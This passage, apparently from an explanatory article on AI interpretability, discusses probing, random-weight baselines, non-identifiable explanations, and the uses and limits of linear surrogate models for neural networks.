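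Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. They caution that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from its presence. One way to go further is to test how the network combines its features. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that checking a concept-based explanation requires a surrogate that computes the output from those concepts. They add that simplifying the explanation inevitably makes it less faithful. However, a linear surrogate loses nothing if the output is linear in the concepts.

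### Random networks as a baseline

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what a network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The interpretability paper proposes running the whole analysis on networks with random weights as a similar check on interpretability methods.

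If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

(1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies this test to three kinds of linear probe, using 100 random networks each time:

- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT. At no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks.
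- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better than the random baseline only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places had an R² of about 0.45 on the token embeddings of Pythia-160m, before any block had processed them. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did clearly better than the random ones by the final layers, so the model does add some spatial information of its own.

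A non-significant result doesn't mean the information is absent. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which are largely identifiable from the tokens themselves, and this information survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment test may also lack statistical power. It used 1,000 sentences, and BERT's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so each probe had nearly as many weights as examples.

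Fidelity scores also need to be compared with those for random weights. A wide ReLU layer with random weights has a linear surrogate with an R² of about 0.73 on standard normal inputs, so an R² of 0.73 for a trained layer would not show that training had made it more linear.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Random baselines don't help when several explanations match the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons* calls an interpretability task identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, not counting differences we have agreed to ignore. It illustrates the problem with a tiny network in which the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1.

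An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to 0 reproduces Y perfectly, as do one that keeps only B and one that keeps both. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out keeping both but gives no reason to choose A over B, because they play identical roles.

Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that keeps only A, so only the explanation with both nodes still fits. *The Dead Salmons* notes that when some explanation fits perfectly, adding more questions of this kind can reduce the number that do but cannot increase it.

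Linear surrogates have the same problem. On ordinary inputs A and B are always equal, so the surrogates Y = A, Y = B and Y = A/2 + B/2 are all exact, and the data can't determine the coefficients. This is the case in which the covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. Now suppose one sets A and B independently, each to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best surrogate is then unique:

Y ≈ 1/4 + A/2 + B/2.

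But its R² is only 2/3, because no linear function can represent "either one is enough". The richer test determines the coefficients and also shows that the network is not linear in A and B.

When inputs are nearly equal, the solution is unique in principle, but small differences in the data can change the coefficients a great deal. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows, or at least how much the result varies between datasets and random seeds. One could refit a linear surrogate on resampled data and report the range of each coefficient.

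### Uses that need further tests

A linear surrogate is well suited to estimating average effects. If one switches each feature on or off independently at random, its least-squares coefficient equals

(average output with the feature on) − (average output with it off).

This is true however nonlinear the network is, and even if R² is low. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this general type of surrogate to find which parts of a text a language model relied on for its response. It removes parts of the text in 256 ways, records the log-odds of the original response each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The surrogate's predictions were broadly faithful on randomly chosen examples from one summarization benchmark and two question-answering benchmarks.

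These are effects on the model's output, which may differ from effects in the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that even a faithful explanation of an accurate model doesn't reveal how the phenomenon itself works. For example, a network may predict rain accurately from a barometer reading, and its surrogate may correctly give that reading a large coefficient, but moving the needle by hand won't cause rain.

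Surrogates can also be useful for editing and compressing models, where one can check the result directly. Hernandez and colleagues used linear surrogates to change the facts a model stated. These surrogates often predicted the model's answers poorly, but the researchers judged each edit by running the edited model. One can also test a compressed model on benchmarks, but the test has to include all the replacements at once, because errors grow when one replaces several layers in sequence.

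R² can hide large errors on rare inputs because it averages over all inputs. If R² is 0.99 and all the error falls on one input in a thousand, the root-mean-square error on those inputs is √(0.01/0.001), or about 3.2 standard deviations of the output. A surrogate for a medical or fraud-detection model could therefore have a high R² and still fail on the rare cases that matter. Ruling this out requires collecting such cases and measuring the error on them separately.

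Coefficients can also mislead when features interact. Suppose two passages in a prompt each contain the answer to a question, and the model needs only one of them. As with A and B, a regression fitted to random removals gives each passage a coefficient of 1/2. Someone might conclude that deleting one passage would make the answer much less likely, when it would make no difference as long as the other remained. Adding the product of the two features to the regression would reveal the interaction, but 100 features have 4,950 such products.

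The surrogate's error on a new distribution of inputs has a guaranteed limit only if that distribution resembles the old one. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as before, the surrogate's mean squared error against the network grows at most k-fold. This limit does not cover inputs that were absent before. Eshbaugh's network was trained without homes from the top or bottom tenth of incomes, and the surrogate's fidelity on the middle incomes did not indicate that it would hold up in one excluded group and fall to 0.289 in the other.
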